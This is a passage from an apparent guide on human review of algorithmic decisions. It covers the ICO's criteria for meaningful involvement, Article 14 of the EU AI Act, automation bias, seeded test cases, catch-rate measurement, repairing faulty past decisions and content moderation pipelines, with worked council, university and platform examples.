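Ben Green, a researcher on the use of algorithms in government, draws a broader conclusion from evidence of this kind. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that they rest on an untested assumption, namely that people can oversee algorithms effectively. His argument runs as follows:

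1. Policies permit governments to use risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them.
2. The evidence suggests that people cannot do what this oversight requires.
3. The condition therefore makes flawed algorithms look acceptable without correcting them.
4. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

Suppose a council is considering software that scores requests for door-to-door transport, and a test shows that one in five of its recommended refusals is wrong. The council would probably reject the software if it had no promise of human review, but because it does, it buys the software and asks an officer to confirm 100 refusals a day. If she catches half of the errors, ten people a day still lose transport they qualify for, and each refusal carries her name. In Green's view, the review requirement has done harm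 here because it made the purchase possible.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show evidence that its planned form of human review works. The public could then examine this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

One objection is that step 2 is too general, because some human review clearly works. Untrained volunteers caught about 80% of the hardest false matches in the face study, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people and AI tends to help where people are better at the task than the AI. But a deployer can rely on this objection only after showing that its own reviewers help, which supports Green's demand for evidence.

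Another reply is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on the EU AI Act, links human oversight to fairness (meaning non-discrimination), accountability and empathy. Like the earlier argument from answerability, this is a good reason to involve people even if they are no more accurate than the software. But it does not justify using software that is often wrong, and it fails if the officer who must answer for a refusal had no real power to change it.

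Green's argument is also strongest where human review is the only safeguard. The EU AI Act adds testing and monitoring for high-risk systems. The Joint Research Centre drew a similar conclusion from its own experiment. It says in the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination, and it calls for clear guidelines on overriding, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and data for decision-makers on their own performance.

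Green and his critics still disagree about who has to prove what before the software goes into use, but Green does not reject all human checks, and his critics can accept that a check may fail. The experiments support putting the burden of proof on the deployer, because reviewers who help with one system can do harm with another, and neither the reviewers nor the people affected can easily tell which is happening. In the council's case, that would mean testing the officer together with the software before the first refusal, and not buying the software if she missed too many wrong refusals.

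## Carrying out a review that can change the decision

A council officer who confirms 100 refusals of door-to-door transport in a seven-hour day has about four minutes for each. Whether she is really reviewing them depends on what she reads in that time and what happens when she disagrees with the software. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

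### The ICO's criteria

The ICO's draft guidance gives five criteria for meaningful involvement. The right-hand column of the table shows how the council's check could fail each one.

| What the criterion requires | How the officer's check could fail it |
|---|---|
| The reviewer assesses the decision at a point where this affects the outcome | She opens the file after the council has sent the refusal |
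| The reviewer can influence the outcome | She can add a comment, but the system sends the refusal regardless |
| The reviewer has the discretion and authority to alter the decision | Her manager has told her to confirm every score below the cut-off |
| The reviewer has the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | She does not know that the software skips scanned letters |
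| The reviewer takes into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision | She sees the score but not the applicant's account of how far he can walk |

Influence and authority sound alike, but an officer can have a working "reject" button and a manager who forbids her to use it.

The ICO describes the list as non-exhaustive and expects reviewers to apply it every time they make a decision about a person, before the decision takes effect. Spot checks therefore do not meet this expectation, because they leave some cases unreviewed. According to Hunton, the regulator added in its November 2026 report on advertising that oversight requires more than checking results afterwards. Organisations should know what personal data a system can access, what actions it may take and at which stages a person can intervene.

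Profiling needs extra care because it can be too complex for a reviewer to easily explain or challenge an output. If the officer sees only "predicted need: 0.22", calculated from 40 characteristics, she has nothing to compare with the medical letter. She would have to find out which facts lowered the score, or assess the application without the score.

The record the ICO asks for has to show how the person was involved, so a log entry of "approved by officer" is not enough, because it shows only that someone was present.

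These criteria are still a draft. The ICO's *Technology*, a list of guidance in preparation, lists the final version for publication in winter 2026. It may appear under the regulator's new name, since the ICO (2026) announced that it would become the Information Commission on 30 September 2026 and keep its regulatory functions.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act adds

The ICO's criteria concern what a reviewer does in each case. Article 14 of the EU AI Act starts with the design of the software. Providers of high-risk systems must build them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, paragraph 4 requires providers to enable the people assigned to oversight, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

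- (a) understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

For software that marks essays, point (c) means that a lecturer can tell whether "0.7" is the share of marks awarded or a confidence score. Point (d) is not met if the software enters marks directly into the student record and she cannot change them. Point (e) matters if she notices that every handwritten script has received zero, because she then needs to stop the whole batch. The ICO's criteria for individual decisions do not mention this power.

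The provider can build these measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A university should therefore ask which measures it has to supply itself, such as training or a procedure for stopping a batch.

Article 14(4) does not specifically require the lecturer to open a script. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that a decision can still be solely automated under GDPR Article 22 even if the provider and deployer have met their duties on awareness and on assigning competent overseers. They rely on the SCHUFA judgment, in which the court looked at how far the final decision depended on the score. A university could buy compliant marking software, train its lecturers and still break data protection law if they approve the marks without reading the scripts.

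### Does it help to be aware of automation bias?

To Laux and Ruschemeier's knowledge, Article 14 is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that a breach of its awareness requirement would be easy to prove, or that awareness is enough.

Awareness is an inner state, and although courts do establish inner states such as intent, a single decision rarely reveals automation bias. An officer who accepts a wrong refusal from the software may have trusted it too much or misread the doctor's letter. To tell which, an investigator would normally need many decisions, and restaging them as an experiment would be slow and expensive.

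The investigator would also need to know the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss recruitment software whose provider treats selection as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The software selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test. But the employer may still consider the selection fair, and discrimination law may require a different analysis. If people disagree about whether the output was wrong, it is hard to show that the overseer was wrong to accept it.

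An overseer who knows about automation bias may still be subject to it. Laux and Ruschemeier list tiredness, workload, task complexity, screen design and accountability among its likely causes. The provider controls the screen design and the deployer controls the workload, but the Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties. A provider might therefore display a warning and assume it has met its duty. The Joint Research Centre's experiment gives little reason to trust such warnings. Pressure to avoid automation bias can also make reviewers reject too many correct outputs.

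Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, a provider cannot just issue information without checking whether it works. If awareness is not enough, they argue, providers and deployers must adopt proportionate, evidence-based measures. For proof, experts could examine the instructions that overseers received and the time stamps of their decisions. If an officer approved 100 refusals at eight-second intervals, an expert could assess her review from the timing without knowing what she was thinking.

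Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), suggests a more direct test in a non-binding guide. The provider includes a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs in a test environment with realistic cases. In the guide's example, a system proposes an amount of aid that does not fit a family's income and needs. The official has to notice the error, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct range. The deployer uses the mode before launch and in training, but never in live operation, because a forced error could lead to a wrong decision in a real case.

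With a forced-error test, the deployer can count how many errors the official found, say 14 out of 20, instead of asking whether she feels aware of automation bias. She may be more alert in a test than in ordinary work, so the result may be too favourable. Even so, Laux and Ruschemeier's objection is much stronger against an on-screen warning than against tested oversight. Courts have not had to choose between the readings of Article 14(4)(b), because the duty does not apply yet.

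### The steps of one review

The following order suits a decision about a person. The same reviewer can usually carry out all nine steps.

1. **Open the original material.** This means the post in its thread, the medical letter or the whole script. A summary by the same software is no substitute, because it may omit the fact that the software missed.
2. **Apply the written standard.** The reviewer notes which rule applies and what has to be true for it to be met.
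3. **Record a first judgement.** "Cannot tell without the second page of the letter" is an acceptable entry. The system should save the judgement so that the reviewer cannot edit it later.
4. **Look at the AI output**, with its score and any evidence it points to.
5. **Resolve any difference.** The reviewer returns to the material to find the fact or rule that explains it. She should change her mind if the software has found a line she overlooked. A high score with no such line explains nothing about this case.
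6. **Obtain missing facts** from the person concerned, a colleague or an archive.
7. **Decide.** The reviewer accepts the recommendation, changes it, or passes the case to someone better qualified.
8. **Write the reasons.** They should name the decisive facts and the rule, so that the person affected and a later appeal reviewer can follow them.
9. **Notify the person** of the result, the reasons, the part the software played and the way to contest the decision.

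Even if the reviewer's first judgement agrees with the output, she has to check whether any information is missing, because both may be based on the same incomplete file.

A refusal should not take effect while the reviewer waits for a document. For high-risk uses, AESIA recommends that a person should usually validate each action before the system carries it out, even when there are many, because the harm may be hard to reverse. It also recommends logging both what the system proposed and what the person finally did. Without both entries, nobody can later tell whether the person accepted or changed the recommendation.

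### Judging before seeing the output

Neither the ICO's draft criteria nor Article 14(4) requires reviewers to judge a case before seeing the software's output. The earlier experiments suggest that people who decide first rely less on wrong advice. Their first judgements also provide evidence of whether they are deciding independently. If an officer's first judgements match the software's output in every case for a month, either the cases are easy or she is seeing the output before she decides.

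The main drawback of judging a request before seeing the software's recommendation is the extra time. Suppose a university receives 300 requests for exam adjustments, and an officer needs 20 minutes to assess one from the beginning but only 8 minutes to check a recommendation. Judging first takes 100 hours in total, and checking takes 40. If the university bought the software to save those 60 hours, judging first eliminates the whole saving.

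It could ask for a first judgement on a random fifth of the requests. That would take 20 hours for those 60 requests and 32 hours for the other 240, or 52 hours in total. But applicants in the other four-fifths would get less protection from the software's influence. A better compromise may be to judge first whenever the software proposes a refusal or a partial grant, and to check full grants with the output visible. But then an officer who is asked to judge first can infer that the software didn't propose a full grant.

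Reviewers can also infer the software's recommendation whenever their queue contains only cases it has flagged. A moderator who receives only proposed suspensions knows what the software recommends before she opens the file, so hiding the score does not help much. The platform has to mix in some accounts that the software did not flag, which adds work but makes her first judgement more independent.

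A reviewer who judges first may also defend her initial "no violation" against good evidence from the software. This risk is greatest in tasks where the software is much better than people, as in the lie-detection experiment. Judging first makes most sense when the reviewer has relevant knowledge, the decision is serious and the original material takes minutes rather than hours to read.

### The conditions around the reviewer

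Faas and colleagues adopt four requirements for an effective overseer from earlier research, and an employer affects all of them. The overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions (which exhaustion can take away), and the intention to do the job properly.

In the researchers' four workshops, the experts who checked AI marks often went through every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases or on answers where they expected the AI to be weak. Some chose answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark, which is understandable, but the serious errors are unlikely to be there. The experts wanted a clear account of their role, insight into how the AI reached its results, a meaningful part in the work, and contact with other reviewers. Four workshops cannot show how common these experiences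 are, but employers could usefully ask their own staff about them.

**Qualifications** have to cover the subject of the decision as well as the software. A psychology lecturer who has completed a course on the marking tool is not qualified to check answers about programming. AESIA recommends training everyone who works with a high-risk system and then assessing their understanding. It also calls for special attention when a new version arrives. Reviewers need to know what has changed, because the new version may make different errors from the ones they have learned to look for.

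**Time per case** should be based on a trial, not the budget. If the council's officers need 15 minutes to read a transport application and its medical evidence, 100 applications a day take 25 hours. An officer who can review for six hours a day will complete 24, so the council needs five officers to keep up. If it gives all 100 to one officer, she will not have time to read most of the evidence.

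Targets for closed cases can make approval the easier choice even when the review screen does not. Suppose an approval takes 4 minutes and a changed decision takes 15, because the reviewer has to telephone the applicant and write new reasons. A reviewer who changes ten decisions finishes 110 minutes behind a colleague who approved the same cases. The target should allow for that time. An employer should not set a quota of overrides, because it would push reviewers to change correct outputs in weeks when the AI makes few mistakes.

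The reviewer also needs to be able to **override the AI without penalty**. Managers can discuss a mistaken override with her, as they would any other error, but they should examine mistaken approvals just as closely. If only overrides lead to questions, she will learn to approve. Requiring a manager's consent for overrides alone has a similar effect. If the manager makes the final decision, he has to read the file himself.

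A second opinion is worthwhile in serious or doubtful cases. Article 14(5) of the AI Act provides a model in its rule on remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions in areas such as law enforcement, the deployer may act on an identification only after at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. An equivalent rule for suspensions or refusals would let either reviewer block the decision.

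Suppose two reviewers each catch 70% of wrong recommendations. If their errors are independent, together they will catch 91%. But if each also objects to 5% of the right recommendations, together they will object to almost 10% of those. The gain in catches will be smaller if both reviewers are missing the same document, and may vanish if the second can see that the first has approved. The deployer therefore has to hide the first opinion from the second reviewer and decide in advance who resolves a disagreement.

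Reviewers need well-designed work as well as breaks to protect them from fatigue. Faas and colleagues warn that monitoring an AI system for long periods can become monotonous and stressful, and can detach experts from the work they trained for. They draw on a model of good work that includes stimulation, mastery, agency, contact with others and tolerable demands. An employer could vary the types of case, limit the hours of continuous review and let staff decide some cases from the start. Laux and Ruschemeier mention similar proposals for reducing bias in courts, including a slower pace, simpler tasks and screens that do not provoke frustration or anger. Neither paper gives a safe number of hours, so employers have to watch their own reviewers for signs of decline.

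### A proposed account suspension

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber about €825 million, as IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reports. Uber had used automated systems to deactivate drivers' accounts without properly informing the drivers or giving them adequate opportunities to object, according to Biçer's *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions* (2026). Some drivers temporarily lost access because Uber suspected them of fraud, such as making unnecessary detours to raise the fare.

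Uber disputes the decision and plans to appeal. In Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026), the company says it ended the temporary fraud suspensions in 2021 and deactivations based on ratings in 2022, and that its current policies include human review. Any company that makes such a claim needs records to support it for a particular driver on a particular day.

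In this invented case, a potter sells most of her work through a social platform. The platform suspends an account for 30 days after two harassing posts within 90 days. Posts that share abuse to condemn it do not count. The software has flagged three of her recent posts (A, B and C) and proposes a suspension. The table compares a completed review of the case with a record that shows only formal approval.

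| | Completed review | Formal approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Effect on the person** | She would lose most of her sales for a month. The account stays active during the review | Blank |
| **Material opened** | All three posts with captions and available replies, and her earlier warnings | No log entry |
| **Standard applied** | Two harassing posts within 90 days, with the exception for condemning abuse | "Harassment policy" |
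| **First judgement** | 10:08. A counts, because she insults a customer and asks followers to send him messages. B does not, because she is showing a threat she received. C is unclear: "You're finished on Saturday", with no thread | None |
| **AI output** | Opened at 10:09. Suspend, confidence 0.94. A, B and C all count | Suspend, confidence 0.94 |
| **Difference** | On B, the software processed the words in the screenshot without her caption. On C, it processed the comment without the thread | None |
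| **Missing facts** | The reviewer found the thread in the archive at 10:20. The comment is a joke to a rival before a pottery contest, and he joked back | None requested |
| **Decision** | No suspension. A warning for A | Approved |
| **Reasons** | One post counts, and the rule requires two | "Violates policy" |
| **Notice to the person** | Names post A and the rule, explains the software's part, and tells her how to contest the warning | Standard suspension notice |
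| **Time spent** | 26 minutes | 8 seconds |

The outcome depends on post C. If it had been a real threat, A and C would have counted as two violations and the suspension would have been correct. But post C was a joke, and a reviewer who relied on the score of 0.94 to resolve her doubt at 10:09 would have wrongly suspended the potter.

The formal approval would be inadequate even if the suspension were right. The reviewer may have had the necessary training and authority, but nothing in the record suggests that he considered the posts. The platform would struggle to show meaningful human involvement under the ICO's criteria. One eight-second approval is weak evidence that he skipped the posts, since he might have read them in another window, but several hundred such approvals in a row would be much harder to explain.

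Even a long record may not reflect a careful review, since a reviewer can paste reasons from the AI output or leave a file open without reading it. The platform can make this harder by automatically logging which items he opened and by hiding the output until he has saved a first judgement. It should also report the error in post B to the team that runs the software. If the software ignores captions, it will keep proposing suspensions for people who share the threats they receive.

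## Measuring whether the review works

To find out how many wrong outputs reviewers accepted, a deployer needs the right answers for a sample of cases, including those where nobody changed anything. Good records aren't enough, because each can show only that one reviewer considered one case properly.

### Override rate and catch rate

Suppose reviewers check 1,000 outputs and change 30 of them, an override rate of 3%. Whether that is good depends on how many of the 1,000 were wrong. If there were 80 errors, and the reviewers corrected 24 of them but also changed 6 right outputs into wrong ones, then:

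- the catch rate is 24 ÷ 80, or 30%;
- the number of errors left is 80 − 24 + 6, or 62.

The review has cut the error rate only from 8% to 6.2%. With different software, the same override rate could mean flawless reviewing or reviewing that does harm:

| Wrong outputs in 1,000 | Outputs changed | Wrong ones corrected | Right ones spoiled | Catch rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 30 | 24 | 6 | 30% | 62 |
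| 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 10 | 30 | 5 | 25 | 50% | 30 |

A manager who checks only the overrides will miss the problem in the first row. She would find that 24 of the 30 overrides were right, a respectable 80%, but would not see the 56 errors her staff accepted.

The deployer can estimate those 56 by having other people judge a random sample of the accepted outputs again. These reviewers need the original material and should not see the AI output or the first reviewer's decision. If they re-review 200 of the 970 accepted outputs and find 12 errors, the error rate in the sample is 6%. That suggests about 58 errors among all 970 and a catch rate of 24 ÷ 82, or 29%. With a sample of this size, the true catch rate could be from about 20% to 40%. The deployer can be fairly sure that most errors are getting through, but it could not tell whether a training course had raised the catch rate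 from 30% to 35%.

Re-reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly objected to 2% of the correct outputs, a re-review of all 970 would add about 18 false alarms to the 56 real errors. A second re-reviewer should therefore judge each disputed case without knowing the first one's decision.

The override rate is still useful as a warning. If it falls from 3% to 0.5% in a month, the software may have improved, the routing may have changed, or the reviewers may have stopped reading. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO said that monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely accept the outputs and cannot show that they genuinely assessed them. The second condition matters as much as the first, because reviewers should often agree with accurate software.

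### Seeded cases

Random re-review is inefficient when the AI makes few errors. If 1% of outputs are wrong, re-reviewing 1,000 of them will turn up about ten errors, too few to reliably estimate how often reviewers catch them. Deployers can use seeded cases instead. The deployer takes a case with a known right answer, attaches a wrong AI output, and places it unannounced in a reviewer's queue to see whether the reviewer corrects it.

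The best test cases come from finished cases in which the software was wrong. The deployer may have some from its test before first use, and each re-review will supply more. Two qualified people should confirm the right answer. The deployer then replaces names and other identifying details but keeps the software's original score and wording. Invented errors may be cruder than real ones, which would make the catch rate look too high.

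Some seeded test cases should have correct outputs, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would score 100%. Making some seeds correct also limits how much the test raises the error rate. If the software is wrong on 1% of real cases and the deployer makes 5% of the queue incorrect seeds, almost 6% of what the reviewer sees is wrong. That is nearly six times the usual rate, and it may make her more alert than she would be without the test.

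Reviewers can recognise seeded test cases from small details. A moderator may notice that a post is about last year's election, and an officer may be suspicious of a medical letter with the names blacked out. Test cases should therefore arrive at ordinary times, in the usual format and with the usual information missing from the file. The deployer also has to retire them after a few uses because reviewers tell each other about them.

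Reviewers should know that seeds exist, though not which cases they are. They should also know what will happen if they miss one.

**Preventing seeds from affecting real people** takes some technical work. The system has to identify a seed even though the reviewer can't, and it must block the removal, refusal or notice that would normally follow her decision. If she asks for a missing document, the request should go to a colleague running the test, not to the applicant whose old file became the seed. Seeds must also stay out of the deployer's ordinary statistics and any data the provider uses for training.

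Seeding goes further than AESIA's forced-error mode, which runs only in test environments. Using a closed case with every outgoing action blocked avoids much of the danger of a live test and shows ordinary work better than a test environment does. If the system cannot reliably block those actions, the deployer should stay with the test environment. The ICO's *Human review*, written for technical and compliance staff, is less restrictive. It suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately supplies misleading information to check that the reviewers' input is meaningful.

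**Samples of seeded errors are usually small.** If a reviewer catches 35 of 50 seeded errors, the catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 81%. Estimating the rate to within five percentage points would take more than 300 seeded errors. A reviewer who handles 40 cases a day, 5% of them seeded errors, sees two a day, so reaching 50 takes five working weeks. If a colleague catches 40 of 50, the difference between the two reviewers could easily be due to chance. A deployer can pool the results to judge the process as a whole, but a ranking of individual reviewers would mostly reflect chance.

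Seeds also measure only the kinds of error that someone thought to include. The random re-review can reveal other kinds, so a deployer needs both.

### How exam boards use seeds

Exam boards in England have used seeds for years to check human examiners. Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) describes the method that most boards use for on-screen marking. Before marking starts, senior examiners choose some students' answers and agree on the right mark for each. The board mixes these seeds at random into the examiners' work. An examiner whose mark is very different from the agreed one may have to stop, retrain and pass a check before continuing. The board may also check and correct that examiner's earlier marking.

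*Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016), a technical report for Ofqual, describes the seeding procedure at four exam boards. Seeds typically make up about 5% of an examiner's allocation. They are real candidates' answers, but the candidate always receives the senior examiners' "definitive mark", so an examiner's bad mark on a seed does not harm the candidate. A deployer can provide the same protection by using as seeds only cases that it has already decided properly.

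Continuous seeding can also reveal a decline during the marking period, since a reviewer who passed a test in September may be exhausted by December. *Which is better one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers* reports that boards continuously analyse the results for signs that an examiner's marking is becoming inaccurate.

However, the results depend heavily on the seeds. In 2015, examiners gave exactly the definitive mark in about 95% of 2.2 million markings of physics seeds. Physics questions are mostly short and objective, and Rhead and colleagues found that exact agreement fell as questions carried more marks. Examiners may also agree perfectly on a seed because the candidate left the answer blank. Rhead and colleagues recommend choosing seeds from the whole range of marks, and warn against removing those that many examiners fail, which would improve the figures but weaken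 the check.

The definitive mark can also be wrong, and Rhead and colleagues suggest this may be the case when most examiners agree on a different mark. They also note that, in some systems, examiners may mark seeds whose definitive marks they helped to set, or may remember feedback from an earlier attempt. Either would make marking look more consistent than it is.

WJEC's *Marking of examination scripts* states that examiners mark eight seeds for each question without seeing the marks a senior examiner has already given. Eight good results on one question are reassuring, but by the formula for samples without errors, they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%.

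Examiners mark a seed without seeing a suggested mark, whereas a lecturer who checks AI marks sees the software's mark first. The boards' results therefore provide little evidence about automation bias. To measure that bias, a university has to give the lecturer a seed with a wrong mark from the software and see whether the lecturer changes it.

### Signs that can mislead

Re-reviews and seeds cost money, so deployers also look at figures that their systems already record. These can show where to investigate, but any worrying figure can have an innocent explanation, and the review can be faulty even when the figures look good.

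Decision time is the easiest measure to collect. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, a 1,200-word medical letter takes five minutes, so an officer who refuses requests supported by such letters in 20 seconds has not read them. But a moderator may need only three seconds for obvious spam, and it would be unfair to treat her speed as carelessness. A long time is weak evidence of careful review, because the reviewer may have left the file open during a break. Comparing times for similar cases is more informative.

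A deployer can measure disagreement by sending the same cases to two reviewers separately. Frequent disagreement may be due to a vague rule rather than poor reviewers. When most cases have the same outcome, reviewers can agree often without reviewing carefully. Two people who each approved a random 95% of cases without reading them would agree on about 90%. Two reviewers who accepted every AI output would agree on 100% but would catch no errors.

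Override rates are harder to interpret across groups, because equal rates can mean that reviewers are catching a smaller share of the errors in one group. Suppose reviewers change 3% of outputs for both home and international students, but the software is wrong on 4% of home students' cases and 12% of international students' cases. The reviewers can have caught at most 75% of the errors for home students and 25% for international students. Unequal override rates may be a sign of good reviewing, because the reviewers are correcting software that fails one group more often. The deployer has to compare the share of errors caught in each group, but small groups will often have too few errors to do this reliably.

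The deployer should also break the figures down by the software's recommendation. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes hiring managers who weigh up a successful candidate's score, profile and responses, but reject another candidate with a click because of a low score. Suppose a firm spends 15 minutes on each of 100 high scorers and 10 seconds on each of 900 low scorers. The average is about 100 seconds per application, which hides the fact that nobody is reviewing the rejections.

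A reviewer's written reasons are better evidence of independent review if they mention a decisive fact that appears in the original material but not in the AI output. Wording is a less reliable test. Repeating the output word for word can be a sign that the reviewer added nothing, but a tester who has confirmed an accessibility checker's finding that "form field has no label" has little reason to rephrase it. New wording doesn't prove that the reviewer thought about the case either, because a language model can paraphrase the output in a second.

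### What regulators expect in logs and audits

The ICO expects organisations to log when and why a reviewer overrides an AI decision, and to log reviewers' decisions more generally, including what they considered. The general log is essential for measurement, because an organisation that records only overrides can calculate its override rate but has no list of accepted outputs to sample at random.

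The ICO wants audits to follow a written plan that sets out the test criteria, the sampling method and size, the target accuracy and the tolerable error. Senior managers should receive the results. If another company supplies the reviewers, the deployer has to check that they review at the right stage and as instructed. The ICO leaves the numbers to the organisation. A university might re-review 200 accepted marks each term, and return to manual marking if the estimated error rate after review exceeds 2%.

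An auditor can test the log by choosing ten finished cases and trying to reconstruct them. For each one, she needs the software version and the record of the review, from the material the reviewer opened to the written reasons. She also needs to know how many cases the reviewer had that day, which helps explain a missed error, though few organisations would think to record it.

The AI Act's minimum of six months for automatic logs may be too short for this work. If a fault is found after a year, the deployer will need older records to identify the people it affected. Keeping medical letters or private messages for longer creates a risk under data protection law, so the deployer should decide how long each type of record might realistically be needed for a repair.

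### Repairing past decisions

Suppose the council finds in a re-review that its software for scoring transport requests treats every scanned medical letter as missing. Correcting only that case would leave the error in place for everyone else who sent a scanned letter.

The council first has to stop using the software's recommendations, or limit the software to files without scans if it can reliably identify scans before the software processes them. The ICO suggests planning a fallback in advance, such as a manual or partly manual process, and agreeing how long to use it while the developers repair the system.

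Next, the council searches its earlier cases for the feature that triggers the fault. If it waited for appeals, it would find only the people who complained, and a fault can affect many people before anyone notices it, as the Massachusetts scoring error in the section on marks illustrates. Suppose the council has processed 6,000 requests, 900 of which included scanned letters, and 400 of those 900 were refused or only partly granted. Reassessing the 400 at 15 minutes each would take an officer 100 hours. The 500 full grants are less urgent because ignoring medical evidence would rarely have led the software to grant more.

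The fault may affect more requests than first diagnosed. The council could check a random 300 of the 5,100 requests without scans. If it finds no related error, the error rate is probably below 1%, but up to about 50 people could still be affected.

Officers should decide the 400 cases again from the original documents, without seeing the software's recommendation or the old decision. They should start with people who may be missing medical appointments, and the council could provisionally restore those people's transport while they wait. A new decision may not be enough to put things right, because someone who has paid for taxis since March has lost money as well as a service.

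The council then has to tell the people affected what went wrong, what it has decided, the date the decision applies from, and how to contest it or claim their costs. If the letter mentions only "a routine review", someone who paid for taxis would not know there was anything to claim. The council also needs to tell the provider about the fault, because other councils may be using the same version.

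Before resuming normal use, the council should run the repaired software on the old scanned files and on a fresh random sample, in case the repair has broken something else. It should also add scanned letters to some files as a test of whether its officers now notice when the software has ignored evidence. The ICO warns that reviewers' mistakes can affect an AI system's future decisions. If the provider trains the software on final decisions, it must remove the wrong refusals from the training data.

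The ICO expects organisations to be able to re-review and overturn the decisions of one "rogue" reviewer, much as exam boards may recheck an examiner's earlier marking. Results on seeds can reduce the number of decisions that need re-review. If a moderator passed her seeds until 3 May and then began missing most of them, it makes sense to start with her decisions after that date, and to sample the earlier ones to check when the problem began.

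### Who answers for a missed error

The deployer is accountable for the decision because it chose to use the software, set the threshold and employed the reviewers. The provider is responsible for the software and for what it told the deployer about its limits. Senior managers at the deployer are responsible for giving reviewers enough time and authority. In *Automated Decision Making*, a post for the ICO, Binns and Gallo expect board members, data scientists, business owners and others to actively help ensure that AI applications work as intended. Reviewers are responsible for doing their own work honestly and with reasonable care.

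In practice the blame may fall on the reviewer, as Green warned. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the person closest to an automated system, who had only limited control over it, absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

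The officer who confirms 100 refusals a day fits the description, because she did not choose the software, the caseload or the screen. Official guidance can add to the confusion about who is responsible. AESIA says in one passage that final responsibility for a system's actions lies with the people responsible for the system at the provider and the deployer. In another, on automation bias, it assigns final responsibility for a prediction or decision to the people who interact with the system. An employer could quote the second passage to blame an officer who had four minutes per case.

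A defender of human review can reply that removing the reviewer's responsibility would also be wrong. A moderator who has enough time, training and authority but approves suspensions without opening the posts has failed the people she suspended. If no individual ever had to answer for an approval, reviewers would have less reason to take care.

This reply is sound, but it assumes that the deployer can tell whether a reviewer was careless or the job was impossible. Seeded cases help with that. If 18 of 20 officers miss the same ignored letter, the likely cause is the software, the screen or the training. If one officer misses eight of ten seeds while colleagues with the same caseload miss two of ten on average, her own work needs attention, but the employer should first find out why she missed them. Without such comparisons, the employer has no fair basis for blaming her.

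Records should therefore cover the conditions of the review as well as the reviewer: the time allowed, the number of cases, what the screen showed, and any warning staff gave managers, with the reply. If the officer reported in February that the software was ignoring scanned letters and her manager told her to carry on, he is largely responsible for the refusals in March.

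## Reviewing content moderation decisions

A large platform may check a post several times before deciding what to do with it, and often no person sees the post at any stage. The photograph that a woman took of racist graffiti on her own front door would typically go through these steps:

1. **Matching.** Software converts the photograph into a short code called a hash and compares it with the hashes of material that people have already judged. An exact hash finds only identical files. A perceptual hash also finds altered copies, but may match a harmless picture that looks similar.
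2. **Classification.** If nothing matches, a classifier scores the post for each type of violation.
3. **Applying the written policy.** In a newer method, a language model receives the text of the rule along with the post and returns a label, often with a reason. When the rule changes, staff can edit the text instead of labelling thousands of new examples, though they still have to test the result.
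4. **Human queue.** The platform acts automatically on some outputs and sends others to moderators.
5. **Notice.** If the platform removes the photograph, it tells the woman which rule it applied and how she can object.
6. **Appeal.** She explains that she was reporting abuse, and software or a moderator considers the post again.

A language model could recognise from the caption that she was reporting the graffiti, but only if the platform gives it the caption.

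### What large platforms leave to software

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is moving more content moderation from people to software. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that the company would rely less on moderators from outside firms such as Accenture and had begun testing tools built on language models. According to a statement quoted by Social Media Today, Meta will deploy the tools over the next few years, once they "consistently perform better than our current methods". Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that people will still write the policies and train and evaluate the systems. EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale* adds that people will keep a large role in account appeals and reports to the police.

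It is harder to establish how far the change has gone. OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026) says that AI has replaced about 50% of human moderation at Meta, with a target of more than 90% by late 2026, but this AI-generated summary in an incident database is weak evidence for exact percentages. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (November 2026), a theoretical paper by three Meta employees, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, describes the change more generally. It says that software decides essentially every eligible item within a defined scope unless the law requires human review, and that people's work has shifted from deciding cases to measuring quality.

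The European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database* collects platforms' moderation decisions. In early September 2026, it held 3.8 billion decisions from the previous six months, submitted by 367 platforms, and 43% were fully automated. That percentage is a poor measure of automation on social media because most of the entries come from Google Shopping and nearly all of those concern product listings, according to Maynard, who publishes analyses of the data on a personal blog.

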